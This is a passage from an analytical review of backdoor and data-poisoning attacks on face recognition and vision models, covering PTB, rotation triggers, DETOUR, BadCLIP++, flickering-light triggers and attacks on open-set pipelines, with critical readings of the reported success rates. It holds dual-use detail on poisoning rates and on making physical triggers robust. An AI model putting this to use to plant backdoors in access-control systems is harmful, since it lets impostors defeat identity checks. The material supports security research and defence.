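For every trigger, the worst target with PTB did better than the best target without it. If PTB made no difference, the chance that all five results with it would rank above all five without it is 1 in 252 for any one trigger, and this happened for all four. The differences between triggers are only weak evidence that some work better than others. The gap between the triangle's 82% average and the square's 78% could easily come from the choice of photos.

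An average of 78% over five targets corresponds to 78 successes in 100 classifications, but the description suggests that the researchers reused the same 20 photos for all five models. They refer to the wearer as "the attacker" and don't say how many people posed for the tests. If only one person posed, the results show how the backdoor worked for that person's face, and it might work much better or worse for another wearer. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) used a larger collection of 21,238 face images, with seven common accessories as triggers.

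### From 5 to 100 poisoned photos

For one target, Xue and colleagues tested the attack with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 poisoned photos showing the square. In simple scenes, the attack did about equally well with and without PTB and reached a 100% success rate at 50 photos. In complex scenes, 50 photos gave a success rate of 90% with PTB and 15% without it.

Without PTB, the success rate in complex scenes stayed low even when the researchers added more photos. As in the toy example of the five-pixel strip, more photos of the same kind don't supply the missing conditions.

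At 50 photos, the two success rates are 18 out of 20 (90%) and 3 out of 20 (15%). If the photos were independent draws, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 70% to 97% and 5% to 36%, respectively. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is convincing even for this one target, but the 90% figure is much less precise than it looks. Photos of the same wearer from the same session aren't independent, so there is more uncertainty about other people and places than these intervals reflect.

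This target was probably also a favourable one. In the main test with the same square, the best result among the five targets was 90% and the average was 78%. The average is the better estimate of the effect of 50 photos, and Xue and colleagues use the averages in the abstract of the 2022 version. They give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, which is 50 divided by the 10,000 clean training images.

### Which of the five changes helped?

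Xue and colleagues report no results for any of the five transformations alone, so their experiments don't show which ones the improvement depended on, though other work offers some clues.

Brightness and noise seem unlikely to have mattered much, because changing them across a whole picture had little effect on Wenger and colleagues' larger objects or Li and colleagues' square. Distance and head tilt may also have mattered less than expected, since alignment largely corrects both. Xue and colleagues mention alignment as a normal step in face recognition systems, but report only cropping and scaling their own photos.

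The remaining condition, viewing angle, is the most plausible source of the gain, but this is an inference from other models and other triggers. Alignment can't undo a turn of the head, which makes a square on the forehead narrower and shifts it towards one edge of the visible face. Shrinking and moving the trigger were among the most harmful changes in the webcam study. The conditions could also interact. A black square may be easy to detect in a dim photo or on a turned face, but hard to detect in a dim photo of a turned face.

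Training five more versions, each without one of the changes, would be a simple way to find out. Anyone who tests face recognition systems would then know which conditions to vary first.

### Unusual photos without the trigger

The training program transformed the poisoned photos and left the clean ones alone. Training therefore included only three of the four possible combinations:

| | Unaltered image | Transformed image |
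|---|---|---|
| **Without the trigger** | Correct name | None in training |
| **With the trigger** | Target's name | Target's name |

A model can fit these examples by responding only to the trigger, or equally well by responding to either the trigger or signs of a transformation, such as a tilted face or grainy pixels. Every transformed image was labelled with the target's name, so training did not penalise the second rule. The two rules differ only on faces without the trigger under unusual conditions, and the training data contained no such images.

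In the hypothetical green-hat office, suppose half of the attacker's hat photos are dark and tilted, while all 180 clean photos are bright and upright. The trained model might identify people in green hats as Ana, but it might also identify Chloe as Ana when she arrives without a hat on a dark winter evening.

There is reason to think the trigger was still the main cue. It appeared in every poisoned photo, while the transformations were applied only half the time on average, with different settings each time. The clean images were frames from YouTube videos, which presumably include some turned heads and poor lighting under the correct names. These would have discouraged the model from associating mild versions of these conditions with the target. But the faces are aligned, so strong tilts would be rare, and clean frames wouldn't contain the artificial noise or the distortion of a flat picture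 turned to the side.

The 2021 version includes no photos of the same wearers in the same complex scenes without the trigger, so it does not directly test how much of the 78% success rate is due to the square. If the model assigned 1% of such photos to the target, about what random guessing would give, nearly all of the success rate would be due to the square. If it assigned 60%, the square would have added only 18 percentage points. A high rate is plausible because the model in the webcam study assigned roughly 15% of photos without any trigger to the target, even though its training had not linked the target to unusual conditions.

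The same photos would also test two explanations unrelated to lighting or angle. Xue and colleagues don't say whether the people in the test photos also appeared in the poisoned training photos. If they did, the model could have learned a false name for their faces. The model may also have learned to recognise the researchers' own camera photos, a possibility the 2017 test also left open. Cropping and scaling the photos to match the clean images would have reduced this effect but might not have removed it.

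Comparing the results with and without PTB doesn't rule out either explanation. PTB transforms the whole photo, so it would help the model recognise a familiar face or a certain kind of snapshot under difficult conditions, just as it would help the model recognise the trigger.

The distinction also matters in practice, because a model that identifies people as the same colleague whenever the light is poor would probably attract attention. So would the bandana backdoor, which ordinary hats could activate.

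### When the transformation is the trigger

*BATT*, the 2022 attack by Xu and colleagues, shows that a model can learn to link a transformation to a target without any added object in the picture. The trigger is either a 16-degree counterclockwise rotation or a six-pixel shift to the right. The researchers tested both on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, using pictures 32 pixels wide and a poisoning rate of 5%. In every case, the attack succeeded on more than 99.6% of test images, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

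Xu and colleagues wanted only the chosen setting to activate the backdoor, so they also transformed the remaining training images and kept their correct labels. They used random rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction or random shifts of up to three pixels. This gave the model examples of slightly rotated pictures from outside the target class, which PTB lacked. Settings close to the chosen one still activated the backdoor fairly often.

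The researchers also photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone held at different angles. The model assigned every photo at the chosen angle to the target class and classified the others correctly. They don't report how many photos they took, so the test shows that the attack can work but doesn't give a usable success rate.

None of these experiments involved faces, but *Just Rotate it* describes a face recognition experiment that closely resembles the PTB set-up. It also used VGGFace and 100 people from the YouTube collection, with 100 training images each. The poisoned images showed various people's faces rotated to one fixed angle and labelled with the target's name, with no added object. With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the same as in the PTB experiments, a 30-degree rotation made the model classify 87.4% of test images as the target. This share was 97.2% at 45 degrees and 99.8% at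 90 degrees, but only 28.6% at 15 degrees, probably because ordinary photos already contain small tilts. Clean accuracy never fell below 99.8%.

A few dozen rotated faces can therefore teach this network to treat rotation as a sign of the target. This doesn't prove that PTB had the same effect, because the poisoned images in the rotation experiment shared only a fixed angle, whereas every PTB photo also contained a trigger. The test does show that the poisoning rate in the PTB experiments was high enough for the problem to arise.

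Rotating a picture in software normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which a network could learn as a trigger. *Just Rotate it* avoided this by rotating a larger photo and then cropping it. Xue and colleagues don't say how they filled the corners. Black corners wouldn't explain their success in complex scenes, because a camera photo of a tilted head doesn't have them. The black corners could have made PTB less effective by giving the network an easier cue than the trigger during training.

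However, a link learned from software rotations can carry over to photos of a physically rotated object. Another test in *Just Rotate it* used software-rotated pictures of stop signs as the poisoned images. The researchers then turned a real stop sign and took 30 photos at each angle. With a poisoning rate of only 0.05%, the model misclassified 94% of the 45-degree photos as the target. The background had turned with the sign in the training images but stayed upright in the photos, so the model had evidently learned the angle of the sign itself.

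The obvious remedy is to transform the clean images as well. *Just Rotate it* tested this on faces by randomly rotating every training image, clean or poisoned. The table gives attack success rates for VGGFace with a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Rotation used as the trigger | No random rotation | Up to 15° either way | Up to 30° either way | Up to 45° either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 56.4% | 33.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
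| 30° | 95.3% | 88.2% | 53.1% | 22.5% |
| 45° | 99.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| 90° | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

After training on many correctly labelled faces at a certain angle, the model no longer strongly associates that angle with the target. But the clean images must be rotated over a wider range than the trigger. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees nearly eliminated the 15-degree backdoor, left the 30-degree one working on half the images, and had no effect on the 90-degree one. For PTB, the clean images would need to cover the full range of all five changes, including viewing angles of up to 90 degrees.

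Li and colleagues had taken this precaution with CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. This is some evidence that random transformations can make a trigger robust without becoming triggers themselves, but it doesn't cover faces or changes in angle and light.

### The 2022 version and clean accuracy

The journal version appeared in *Computers & Security* in July 2022. In it, Xue, He and colleagues, in *PTB*, added a second collection of faces, the VGG Face dataset. The abstract gives these attack success rates for complex scenes:

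| Trigger | YouTube, without PTB | YouTube, with PTB | VGG Face, without PTB | VGG Face, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 5% | 78% | 21% | 78% |
| Triangle | 11% | 82% | 20% | 86% |
| Glasses | 9% | 79% | 13% | 85% |

The gain therefore doesn't depend on one set of clean images. For the square, the improvement was 57 percentage points on the second dataset instead of 73, because the attack without PTB did somewhat better there. Repeating the test does little to show whether the trigger was responsible, because a model could link unusual conditions to the target with either dataset. The abstract doesn't mention photos without the trigger or tests of each transformation alone, but it reports that the attack evaded three backdoor defences.

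Both versions state that the attack doesn't affect the model's normal performance. The 2021 version defines a measure for this, the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model minus that of the poisoned one, but never gives a value. The only published clean accuracy is the 96.33% from before the attack, and the 2022 abstract gives no figure. With 2,000 clean test images, a loss of one percentage point would mean 20 more errors, which the researchers could easily have measured. Readers can't check the claim, but it is plausible because many other attacks with few poisoned images barely changed clean accuracy.

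The clean test images were untransformed and came from the same aligned video frames as the training images, so even a clean accuracy of exactly 96.33% after the attack wouldn't show that the model behaved normally on faces in bad light or seen from the side. A model that labelled every tilted or badly lit face as the target could still have recognised nearly all the clean test images.

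## Simulated transformations compared with views taken by a camera

PTB imitates a turned head by turning the whole photo, as if the face were printed on a card. But a camera that moves round a real head records the sides of it, which a frontal photo doesn't show. One flat photo is therefore enough to imitate some physical changes easily, but not others. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from related work, such as studies of object detection and of attacks that don't use a backdoor.

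### What a flat photo leaves out

Scaling a photo, rotating it within the picture and brightening it are easy, because software only has to move pixels or multiply their values. Turning a head is different. Suppose a pair of glasses has a front 14 cm wide and side arms 14 cm long. If the wearer turns by an angle θ, the front appears 14 cos θ wide and the nearer arm 14 sin θ long (ignoring perspective). Software that turns a frontal photo gets only the front right:

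| Turn of the head | Front of the glasses | Side arm, real photo | Side arm, turned flat photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 14 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 30° | 12.1 cm | 7 cm | 0 cm |
| 60° | 7 cm | 12.1 cm | 0 cm |
| 90° | 0 cm | 14 cm | 0 cm |

At 60 degrees, the arm accounts for 63% of the visible width of the real glasses and is missing from the simulated ones. A model trained on flat photos that were turned to simulate these angles might still respond at 30 degrees, when most of the front is visible, but at 90 degrees nothing in its training resembles the camera's view. Wenger and colleagues used flat editing to add sunglasses to training photos, and real sunglasses activated the resulting backdoor, but their volunteers mostly faced the camera.

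Shading also depends on shape. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the lamp. If the lamp is 60 degrees to one side, skin that faces it gets full light, the middle of the forehead gets half, and the far temple gets none. Brightening or darkening the photo multiplies all three by the same number. Glare is even harder to simulate, because a shiny lens reflects the lamp towards the camera only at certain angles. A sticker also bends with the forehead under it. Software needs the shape of the face and the object to calculate these effects.

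### Estimating the missing shape

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, estimate a face's three-dimensional shape from a single photo. They studied adversarial patches and criticised earlier methods for relying on flat transformations such as rotation, shifts and noise. Their software uses a network that generates three-dimensional faces, and adjusts the generated face until its frontal view resembles the photo and a recognition model gives both images similar embeddings. It then places the patch on the face's surface and calculates how the face would look from other viewpoints and under other lighting.

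Yang and colleagues report that patches designed with these views worked better than earlier ones, both in simulation and on real faces. The improvement might be larger or smaller for a backdoor, because the attacker changes the model instead of computing a pattern. The same software could also produce test images for checking models for backdoors. It suits stickers and tattoos best, since the patch changes the colouring of the face but not its shape. Glasses stand away from the face, and their arms would need a separate shape.

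The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes methods that model further physical effects. PadvFace simulates sticker deformation, lighting changes and colour errors. AT3D designs a 3D-printed object to wear on the face, so the software has the object's shape from the start.

### A mug photographed from several sides

*DETOUR* uses photographs of a real object instead of estimating its shape. It attacks object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. Its triggers are views of a mug, taken by moving a camera around it. For each pass through the training data, the attack selects one view and pastes it into the poisoned images, with a new random size and position each time. The attacker controls training and poisons 30% or 70% of the images, depending on the goal.

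The researchers compared the attack with BadNets, whose trigger was always in the top left corner during training. They tested both by moving a 50-pixel trigger across 640-pixel-wide pictures in steps of 50 pixels.

| Attack | Goal | Success in the corner | Average over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Average of six goals | 94.37% | 20.54% |
| *DETOUR* | Average of six goals | 94.16% | 91.35% |
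| BadNets | Label every object "person" | 85.23% | 4.45% |
| *DETOUR* | Label every object "person" | 84.72% | 82.60% |

The "person" goal is the most similar to an attack on a face classifier because it has a single target label. The two attacks did equally well in the corner, so *DETOUR*'s advantage came entirely from the other positions.

The comparison varied view, size and position together, so it doesn't show how much the photographed views contributed. Position probably mattered most, since that is mainly what the test measures. In a preliminary experiment with a plain patch, training at two positions instead of one raised average success from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, though success was still concentrated near the trained positions. Size mattered too. A detector trained only with a 50-pixel patch responded to it 87% of the time, to a 100-pixel version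 about 70% of the time, and to a 10-pixel version less than 10% of the time. In the webcam study, shrinking the trigger also weakened the attack more than enlarging it did.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of trigger size. They modified an existing attack that makes objects disappear from a detector's output, using random trigger sizes during training instead of a fixed one. Depending on the detector, the success rate rose from 32–38% to 55–80%. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already varied the trigger's size to imitate distance.

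In the main test of *DETOUR*, software pasted photographs of the mug, taken from different angles, into both the training and the test pictures, so the mug didn't take on the light of the scene. The test views also appear to come from the same set as the training views, which leaves open whether a new angle would work. The claim that cameras can reliably activate the backdoor therefore goes beyond the evidence. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained on software-made triggers responded poorly to physical ones, for example on traffic signs.

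The result about position matters less for face recognition than for object detection, because glasses sit in nearly the same place on every aligned face, although a card held beside the face could be almost anywhere. The photographed views would be more useful, but a mug is an easy object because it looks much the same from every side apart from its handle. Glasses look different from different sides and turn with the head, so pasting a side view of them onto a frontal face would create a picture that no camera could take. Photos of people wearing the glasses, such as those Chen and colleagues took from five angles, avoid this problem.

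### What alignment undoes

In a complete face recognition system, alignment reverses most of the effect of stepping back or tilting the head, but it can't restore lost detail. A face 56 pixels wide in the camera picture will look blurred once it is enlarged to fill a 112-pixel image. To imitate distance, software should therefore rely more on blurring the face than on shrinking it. Shrinking poisoned images after alignment would train the model on face sizes it rarely receives in use.

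Alignment also doesn't remove the effect of a head turn. The turn brings the eyes closer together in the picture but leaves the distance from eyes to mouth about the same, and no single change of scale corrects both. Viewing angle should therefore still matter in a complete system. Of the five changes in PTB, a flat photo imitates this one worst.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measures a parallel effect, though it involves no backdoor. It studies small changes that people can make to their photos before posting them, so that face recognition systems no longer match them. Researchers have usually tested this protection by resizing the whole photo and giving it to the model, but systems in use align and crop the face first. One method protected 92.9% of photos in the usual test, but only 86.0% of the same photos after alignment.

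Parlayıcı and colleagues then added the steps of the real system one at a time, using 300 photos. Resizing the face differently lowered the result by 9.5 percentage points. Cropping and rotation each lowered it by 0.4 points, and errors in locating the landmarks raised it by 3.8. The face was 1.28 times as large in the aligned image as in the resized photo, so the changes reached the model at a different size from the one they were computed for.

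They tried two remedies, both of which involved computing the protective changes again:

| How they computed the changes | Success after alignment | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| For the resized whole photo | 86.0% | |
| With random rescaling | 92.2% | 6.15 points |
| With the actual alignment step | 98.2% | 6.08 points |

Random rescaling recovered most of the original 6.9-point loss without any knowledge of the alignment. Including the real alignment step doubled the gain, to 12.22 points. The proportions could be very different for a backdoor, because the protective changes are fine patterns computed for networks that stay fixed, while a poisoned model can learn to respond to a thick black frame at many sizes. Rotation had only a small effect, but the photos came from FFHQ, a collection in which the faces are already upright, so alignment had little rotation to correct.

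The study also indicates how precise alignment is. Two widely used detectors placed the landmarks 3.24 pixels apart, or about 1.8 pixels in the aligned image. An error of that size could matter for a trigger as small as the 3-pixel square in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it would hardly affect a sunglasses trigger.

### Printed stickers on fruit and household goods

*BadCLIP++* compares edited images directly with camera photos. The backdoor made CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, choose "banana". The trigger was a small square resembling a QR code, pasted at random positions in the training images. The researchers printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on fruit, vegetables, packages and household goods. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and light, and sometimes bent the stickers or covered part of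 them.

| Attack | Success on edited images | Success on photos of stickers |
|---|---|---|
| *BadCLIP++* | 99.99% | 65.03% |
| BadNets | 97.00% | 17.86% |
| TrojVQA | 98.25% | 16.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 0% |

(The sixth attack, VLTrojan, had barely worked on edited images either.)

Success on edited images was a poor predictor of success on photos. BadCLIP did slightly better than BadNets on the edited images but failed on every photo. Pasquini and Böhme's printed square did about as well as a digital one, but their volunteers held it in the same place as the digital version, while the stickers changed in several ways at once.

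The random positions may have helped *BadCLIP++*, but its pattern and training method also differ from those of the other attacks. The researchers tested the contribution of these parts only on edited images. They acknowledge that the trigger is still sensitive to angle, light and partial covering. A flat sticker is also easy to simulate, since software can calculate how it looks from any angle. Sunglasses on a moving head or a tattoo on a cheek would be harder.

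### Light as the trigger

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, tested a trigger made only of light. Their lamps flickered too fast for people to notice. Many cameras read a picture line by line, so the flicker appeared as stripes across the face. The attacker needs this light when the victim enrols and again when the attacker stands in front of the camera.

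In simulation, the attack succeeded up to about 88% of the time within three attempts. With real lamps and two phones, the rate was between 10% and 40%. That test had five participants, who formed ten pairs, so the best result was four successes in ten. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that result would be 12% to 74%, which is below the 82–88% that coloured stripes achieved in the simulated version of the same task.

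Unlike the 2017, webcam and PTB tests, the camera test checked how often the systems accepted one participant as another without the attack. They never did, so the successes can't be errors that would have happened anyway. But nobody retrained the models for this test. The stripes were in the enrolled photo, and the systems matched two striped faces. The result is therefore evidence about how well software can simulate a physical trigger, but not about rules learned from poisoned training data. Li, Wang and colleagues studied those rules only in simulation.

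The real stripes, photographed against a white curtain, had nearly the same colours and widths as the simulated ones. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why the attack still did worse than in simulation, but they didn't test them separately. The participants and lighting differed from those in the photo collection used to choose the stripes, and the cameras added noise. Automatic exposure could also change the strength, width and colour of the stripes from one photo to the next. In one set-up, the success rate fell from 20% with the lamp one metre from the phone to zero at one and a half metres.

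## Complete systems that recognise people they were not trained on, 2025–2026

*Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) lists eight earlier attacks, of which only the flickering lamps had a fully open-set test. Open-set systems compare the embeddings of people who weren't in the training data. Two recent studies planted backdoors in such systems. One found that standard attacks work badly unless the attacker also changes the training loss, while the other succeeded with poisoned data alone. Differences in training data and thresholds probably explain most of this disagreement. For a trigger that anyone can wear, the attacker also needs an accomplice who enrols while wearing it. When people held the same sticky note up to a camera, a system with a poisoned extractor matched about 70% of pairs photographed on the same day, but only about 20%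 of pairs photographed on different days.

### Why someone has to enrol with the trigger

In the invented office, the poisoned photos tied a green hat to the output "Ana". Suppose a supplier uses the same kind of photos to train a feature extractor, the network that computes embeddings, and sells it to a hospital. The hospital doesn't need the layer that names the people in the training set. It stores an embedding for each of its own employees instead, and Ana isn't one of them.

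The extractor still gives everyone in a green hat a similar embedding, close to those of Ana's photos. But nobody in the hospital's database has an embedding like that, so a stranger in a green hat matches no one. An insider can change this by enrolling in the hat. The hospital then stores the "green hat" embedding under the insider's name, and anyone in such a hat matches it. (If Ana herself joined the staff, her ordinary enrolment photo would probably have the same effect.)

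Needing an insider limits what an attacker can gain. In the hospital, people in green hats get only the insider's access rights, and the system records every entry under the insider's name. Against a closed-set classifier, by contrast, the attacker can choose a target who knows nothing about the attack. Someone also has to accept an enrolment photo that shows the trigger, which is more likely when employees upload their own pictures than when a guard takes them.

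An attacker can avoid this requirement by choosing one impostor and one victim before training, as in the example of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. Unnervik did this using FaceNet, a common feature extractor, and almost 500,000 photos of 10,575 people. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and clean accuracy was 86%. The victim can enrol normally, but the training data must include photos of both people. Unnervik also found that open-set models were slower to train than closed-set classifiers and more sensitive to the training settings.

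### Standard attacks at fixed false match rates

Voth and colleagues planted standard backdoors in classifiers based on four face recognition models, then used the models' embeddings for open-set comparisons. The classifiers distinguished among 5 to 100 people. The triggers included a hat, a red square, real sunglasses and sunglasses edited into the images.

The researchers set each threshold to give a fixed false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. They then measured the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons that should have matched but didn't. For images with the trigger, a non-match means that the model failed to link the wearer to the target identity. The table gives this rate for real sunglasses and models trained on 100 people:

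| Model and images | 0.01% false matches | 0.1% false matches | 1% false matches | 10% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, no trigger | 68.5% | 51.2% | 32.7% | 14.6% |
| ArcFace, sunglasses | 81.3% | 53.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| MagFace, no trigger | 70.0% | 53.3% | 34.5% | 16.2% |
| MagFace, sunglasses | 96.6% | 81.5% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| QMagFace, no trigger | 73.8% | 56.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
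| QMagFace, sunglasses | 96.3% | 81.4% | 54.0% | 14.8% |

(FaceNet's figures for this trigger mostly repeat ArcFace's at the two strictest thresholds, which looks like a copying error.)

At a false match rate of 0.01%, the limit in NIST's guidelines, the attack worked in about 19% of comparisons with ArcFace and fewer than 4% with the other two models. At a false match rate of 1%, it worked in 77% of comparisons with ArcFace. Whether the standard attack counts as failing therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

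The damage to ordinary recognition is the stronger reason to call these attacks impractical. At the strictest threshold, the models rejected more than two thirds of comparisons between photos of the same person, and no operator would keep a door system that turned away so many employees. The damage was smaller when the classifier was trained on more people. With ArcFace and a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of genuine comparisons it rejected fell from 97.1% for 5 people to 51.2% for 100. Small training sets may have caused much of the problem.

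Whether the attack worked better with real or edited sunglasses varied by model. At a false match rate of 1%, it failed more often with real sunglasses than with edited ones on ArcFace (22.9% versus 5.3%), but less often on MagFace (46.6% versus 76.8%) and QMagFace (54.0% versus 72.5%).

As a remedy, Voth and colleagues propose a new training loss called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), an earlier thesis by one of the same researchers, describes its two parts. One is meant to keep the model's behaviour normal on images without a trigger, and the other to produce the false match when the trigger is present. Dane calls the resulting attack highly effective. However, an attacker who controls only the training data can't change the loss, because it is part of the training program.

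### Poisoned data alone

Le Roux and colleagues left the loss unchanged and poisoned only the data. They took five feature extractors already trained for ordinary face recognition and trained them for another 70 passes through a dataset of thousands of people, in which 5% of the images carried a trigger and the label of one target identity. In tests of the extractor alone, with either a small square or faint stripes across the whole face as the trigger, the attack succeeded on every pair of different people wearing the same trigger.

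Their losses belong to a family that modern face recognition systems commonly use. ArcFace, which gave its name to one of the models in the previous table, is an example:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\varphi_j}}$$

During training, each person has a direction in the embedding space. The angle between the photo's embedding and the direction of the person named on the label is $\varphi_y$, and the angle to another person's direction is $\varphi_j$. The scale $s$ is fixed, and $m$ is a margin that increases the measured distance between the embedding and the labelled person's direction.

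Suppose an embedding is 40 degrees from the labelled person and 60 degrees from the nearest other person. An ordinary classifier already gives the right name. With a margin of 30 degrees, the formula adds 30 to the 40 degrees, making 70, so the loss stays high and training keeps moving the embedding towards the labelled person. The formula counts the labelled person as nearest only when the embedding is less than 30 degrees from them.

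If the photo shows Ben in a green hat and the label is "Ana", the same pull moves it towards Ana. Across many such photos, the network learns to place everyone in the hat close to one direction, and therefore close to each other. An open-set backdoor needs this closeness, and the false labels are enough to produce it.

The small square still worked at much lower poisoning rates. On one extractor, MobileFaceNet, at least 99.5% of pairs matched in every test collection when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned. The attack failed at 0.01%, so the limit for this set-up lies between those two rates. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the trigger when too few batches (the groups of images processed at each training step) contain a poisoned image. With 1,024 images per batch, 0.05% is about one poisoned image in every two batches, and 0.01% is about one in every ten.

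The researchers also conclude that the backdoors don't affect ordinary recognition. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the MobileFaceNet poisoned with the square rejected 20.1% of genuine comparisons, up from 15.3% before the attack. The rate hardly changed for ResNet50 and fell from 30.7% to 26.3% for GhostFaceNet. The results show no consistent damage, and nothing close to the damage to the small classifiers.

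### Why the two studies differ

The standard attacks came from a different kind of training, and the two studies also measured success differently:

| | Standard attacks tested by Voth and colleagues | Data poisoning by Le Roux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 5 to 100 | Thousands |
| Training | As a closed-set classifier | With a loss designed for open-set recognition |
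| False match rate without a trigger | Fixed at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% | About 0.7% to 14% in complete systems |

Le Roux and colleagues label the figures in the last entry as false rejections of clean faces, but the figures must be false match rates. One extractor scores above 99% on this measure, and the researchers note that it matched everyone with everyone. A system that accepts everyone would have a false rejection rate of zero. For MobileFaceNet the false match rate was 3.7%, or 370 times the limit in NIST's guidelines.

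The standard attacks would also have looked fairly successful at such a loose threshold, because one that strangers often pass by accident is easier to pass with a trigger. On ArcFace, real sunglasses worked in 77% of comparisons at a false match rate of 1% and in 96% at a rate of 10%.

The small classifiers probably recognised ordinary faces so badly because of the number of people in training and the loss function; the threshold doesn't explain it. A classifier that only has to separate 100 people can do so without learning many features that distinguish everyone else. No study has varied the training data and the loss function separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

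The two findings are compatible. Standard closed-set attacks can fail in open-set recognition even though poisoned data is enough for an attack to succeed when the victim's own training suits the task. An attack that matches every pair at a loose threshold may also match most pairs at a strict one, but Le Roux and colleagues don't report attack success at a fixed false match rate.

### One poisoned network in a complete system

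A match also requires the detector to find the face and the liveness check to accept it. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 pipelines and tested 15 attack scenarios. They poisoned only one network in each backdoor attack. The poisoning rate was 5% or 10% for detectors and 10% for liveness checks.

An attack on the detector can make it report a face where there is only a pattern, or misplace the landmarks on a real face so that alignment rotates the face by about 30 degrees. Neither requires a poisoned extractor. Two people who show the same pattern can match because the system processes the pattern as their face, and the extractor may also score badly aligned faces as similar to each other.

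Most of the tests used eight photos of each of 256 people, enough for about two million pairs of photos showing different people. Software added every trigger to the original picture before face detection. Training included routine flips, crops or colour changes, but the main tests didn't simulate how a worn object looks from different angles or distances. The table shows results from one pipeline. Each percentage covers only the faces or pairs that reached that step, and the overall rate is the product of the three percentages.

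| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Passed liveness | Matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Stripes | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, false face | Square | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Feature extractor | Stripes | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
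| Feature extractor | Square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The test images for a poisoned liveness check were fakes, such as printed photos. The attack aimed to make the check accept a fake with the trigger as a living person.

The last row shows why the extractor isn't always the best network to poison. Nearly every pair that reached it matched, but the liveness check had already rejected four fifths of the faces with the square, although all of them were live. The check accepted 96% of live faces without the square. The highest overall rates come from stripes across the whole face, which are easy to add in software but hard to wear. The glasses are the most relevant trigger that a person could wear, but here they too were only added digitally.

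Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to take over a complete system, but the table supports this only for some combinations of attack and pipeline. When they kept the same poisoned detector and switched to the other liveness check, that check accepted only 1.6% of the faces with misplaced landmarks, and the overall rate fell from 93.4% to 0.9%. An operator therefore can't predict from one pipeline's result how another will behave.

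The square's overall rate rose from 19.8% to 51.3% when a face quality check was added before the liveness check. This result is also hard to explain, because a filter can only remove faces, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

### Matches without a backdoor

When only the liveness check was poisoned, a clean extractor still matched 62.5% of pairs of different people with the same edited glasses. Across the five clean extractors, with the same detector and liveness check, this share ranged from 23.8% to 80.0%. Glasses cover much of the area around the eyes, so two people wearing the same glasses share part of what the extractor uses to compare them. At these thresholds, that was often enough for a match.

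Clean extractors are therefore a useful comparison for the poisoned ones. With stripes, the clean MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of pairs and the poisoned one 95.3%, so the backdoor added little. With a small square, the figures were 2.9% and 97.8%, so the backdoor explains nearly all the matches. The comparison isn't exact, because one test used fakes and the other live faces, and the squares were not identical. Still, it shows that a high match rate among people wearing the same glasses is weak evidence of a backdoor unless a clean model has also been tested.

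Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, describe an attack called FIBA that needs no poisoned training data. They compute a patch that replaces the facial features recognition models rely on most. An insider enrols while wearing it, and the system can then mistake anyone wearing the same patch for the insider. In tests on six models, five commercial services and three devices, the success rate reached 100% in some settings. The researchers call FIBA a backdoor, but it is closer to an adversarial example used at enrolment, because no network learns a hidden rule.

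Le Roux and colleagues tested a FIBA mask, again edited into the images, in the pipeline from the table. The clean extractor matched 97.1% of pairs, but the liveness check accepted only 24.9% of the faces, so the overall rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than the 19.8% for the poisoned extractor with the square. An attacker who already has an insider may therefore gain little by also poisoning the extractor. The main advantage of poisoning is that the trigger can be a small or ordinary object, while FIBA needs a larger and more conspicuous computed pattern.

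These match rates might be much lower at stricter thresholds, but some systems in use may not have strict thresholds. In a survey by Chen, Shen and colleagues, 35 of 73 people who had used face recognition said a system had mistaken them for someone else at least once. These recollections don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how often the systems had worked correctly.

### Attacks that failed

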